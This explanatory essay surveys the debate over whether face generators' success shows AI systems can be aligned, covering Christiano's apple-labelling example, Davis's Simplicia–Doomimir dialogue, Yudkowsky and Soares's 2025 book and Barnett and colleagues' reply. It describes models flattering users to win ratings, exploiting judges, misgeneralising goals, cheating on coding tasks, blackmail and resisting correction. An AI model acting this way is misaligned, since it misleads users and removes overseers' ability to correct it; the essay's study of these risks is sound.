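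Erdil also argued that rare errors matter more when the stakes are high. He guessed that one or two in a million pictures from a face generator would look very unrealistic. At that rate, the 4 billion images people make each week with OpenAI's tools would include at least 4,000 unrealistic ones. Users would delete them, and developers could use them to improve the next model.

If an AI system makes 1,000 irreversible decisions a day and gets one in a million disastrously wrong, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 31 per cent. Ordinary training does very little to prevent such rare errors, because they barely raise the loss.

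*Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the hardest part of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI system to refuse every opportunity to do catastrophic harm, but they can't safely test this by giving it a real one. Face generators have never had to meet this standard, so their success is little evidence of whether an AI system could.

### What a person would call an apple

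If people can't always judge the result, it matters what a network has learned from their judgements. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared two systems that label videos. One predicts what label a person would give. The other has a model of what apples and other things look like, and chooses the label that fits the video. Both systems give the same label to ordinary videos of apples. But if a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, a person might accept, so the first system would label it an apple and the second would not.

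Training data doesn't distinguish the two systems unless it includes cases where their outputs differ. The same ambiguity arises when an AI system is trained to answer questions. It could learn to give the answer it has most reason to consider true, or the answer a person would give. If the people labelling the answers can't spot a certain mistake, the training score won't favour the true answer over the mistaken one.

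One reason for optimism is that the truthful rule may be simpler to learn. Erdil thinks face generators learn faces for a similar reason. A network could in principle learn how human judges work and exploit their weaknesses, but learning faces is easier because people are much more complicated than pictures of faces. He doubts that the same holds for an AI system that acts in the world, since it would need a detailed model of human behaviour anyway and could use that model to work out what would impress its judges.

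Image and text generators also have a more basic protection in ordinary pretraining: nobody judges their output, so training doesn't reward the network for pleasing a rater. Preference tuning removes this protection. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that had learned to flatter users because they approved of its flattering answers, which is close to what we would expect from Christiano's example.

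Zack M. Davis presents this disagreement as a dialogue in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. The optimist, Simplicia, points out that almost no possible computer program produces fluent English or photorealistic images, yet training found programs that do. She asks what would stop it from finding one that makes friendly, moral decisions. The pessimist, Doomimir, answers that a system trained to look good can behave quite differently in situations its training didn't cover.

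Simplicia and Doomimir discuss a video-game agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still went right. Simplicia notes that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games was enough to correct this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure. Her remedy is easy to apply once somebody notices that the original training games don't distinguish collecting the coin from going right, but with a powerful system, somebody might have to notice such an ambiguity before anything goes wrong.

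Simplicia also cites an experiment in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two on average. The correct digit then has three, so the right answer is still the most common. She wonders why mistakes in human ratings should be any more harmful.

The answer depends on whether raters' mistakes are random. If most raters prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with them, the wrong answer is the most common label, and the model will learn it more reliably from more ratings. So Simplicia's example is reassuring about careless raters but not about raters who share a bias.

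### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Some of Grace's critics thought her analogy missed the point, because they had never doubted that an advanced AI system would understand human values. They expected it to understand those values as well as engineering or chemistry, but to pursue something else. Her defenders replied that developers have to give a system its goals before it becomes too powerful to correct, and that in 2008 few people expected a network to have a good model of human values that early.

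Text models have since made the defenders' claim about timing much more plausible. A reader of *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that the leading language models understand people at least as well as other people do. The reader adds that developers can give a model an explicit description of how it should behave, far more detailed than the basic desires for food and comfort that evolution gave us.

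This is evidence about what a system has learned, though, and a system can learn something without acting on it. Base models show a simple version of this gap when they repeat misconceptions they have the information to correct, which doesn't require hidden motives.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reason why knowledge might be easier to train than good behaviour. General reasoning ability helps with almost any task, so it lowers the loss under many different training objectives, even badly designed ones. Acting as people want doesn't help so generally. If an objective rewards something slightly different from what its developers intended, training still makes the model more capable but may not make it behave better.

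In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir accepts that a model has to represent a nice person to predict what one would say. He sees no reason why that representation should end up controlling the whole system, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants take control of your brain. Simplicia replies that he is imagining an agent that existed before training and merely uses a model of people, and that a language model has no such agent separate from the model itself.

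Her reply works well for a generator that only produces text or pictures, because such a program needs only to draw noses reliably, whatever its motive. It works less well for systems that search for ways to reach a goal, because their behaviour in a new situation also depends on which goal they are pursuing. Doomimir expects all powerful systems to work this way, while Simplicia thinks that depends on facts about deep learning that nobody can settle by argument alone. Face generators don't answer this question either, because they don't pursue goals in the world.

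### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't predict which preferences training will produce in an advanced AI system, and that those preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They compare training to evolution, arguing that nobody who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction would have predicted that people would enjoy ice cream.

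They also discount friendly behaviour in today's language models. Those models learned to imitate people, and developers then trained them until they sounded helpful, so we would expect them to sound helpful whatever values they had learned. The same could be said of a face generator, whose developers trained it until its faces looked right. But a good picture is all we want from a face generator, whereas an AI system that only sounds friendly could still do harm.

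*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that this reasoning could make anyone look suspicious. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence we assume they are being generous. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike any in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The paper argues that a theory can't be falsified if it makes no testable predictions about these systems.

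They also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's settings in training, acts directly on everything that determines the network's behaviour. They think gradient descent is closer to human learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too, so in their view "you do get what you train for".

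Generators fit this account well, up to a point. Networks trained on faces produce faces, and those trained on human prose produce similar prose. But a model can learn exactly what its training rewards and still not do quite what its developers wanted. Shapira and colleagues showed how tuning on human ratings can turn a slight bias among raters into frequent flattery.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite flattery as evidence of "alien drives", along with blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are recognisably human, as well as rare. That is a good argument against alien motives, and human-like behaviour is what we would expect from networks trained on human writing. The argument is less reassuring about safety because, as one reader of their essay pointed out, a person who became superintelligent might also be dangerous,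 simply because they wanted things that other people didn't.

Erdil's part in both discussions shows that one can reject the face analogy without being a pessimist about AI. In the earlier conversation, he said he was less worried than Grace was, but that her arguments hadn't persuaded him. The essay he later wrote with Barnett and Besiroglu relies mainly on how today's language models behave and on the chance to correct mistakes along the way, rather than on faces.

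Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer the way cars and planes did, with developers releasing a version, finding its faults and fixing them in the next. They say this is how language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will stop working once an AI system is powerful enough to resist correction, because developers would then have to get its goals right on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. They expect a long period when AI systems can resist control only in some circumstances and people can still learn from failures.

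Image generators improved as Barnett and colleagues describe, but under very favourable conditions. Anyone could see a missing nose or a face made of green goo, these mistakes did no lasting harm, and the generators couldn't stop their developers from training better ones.
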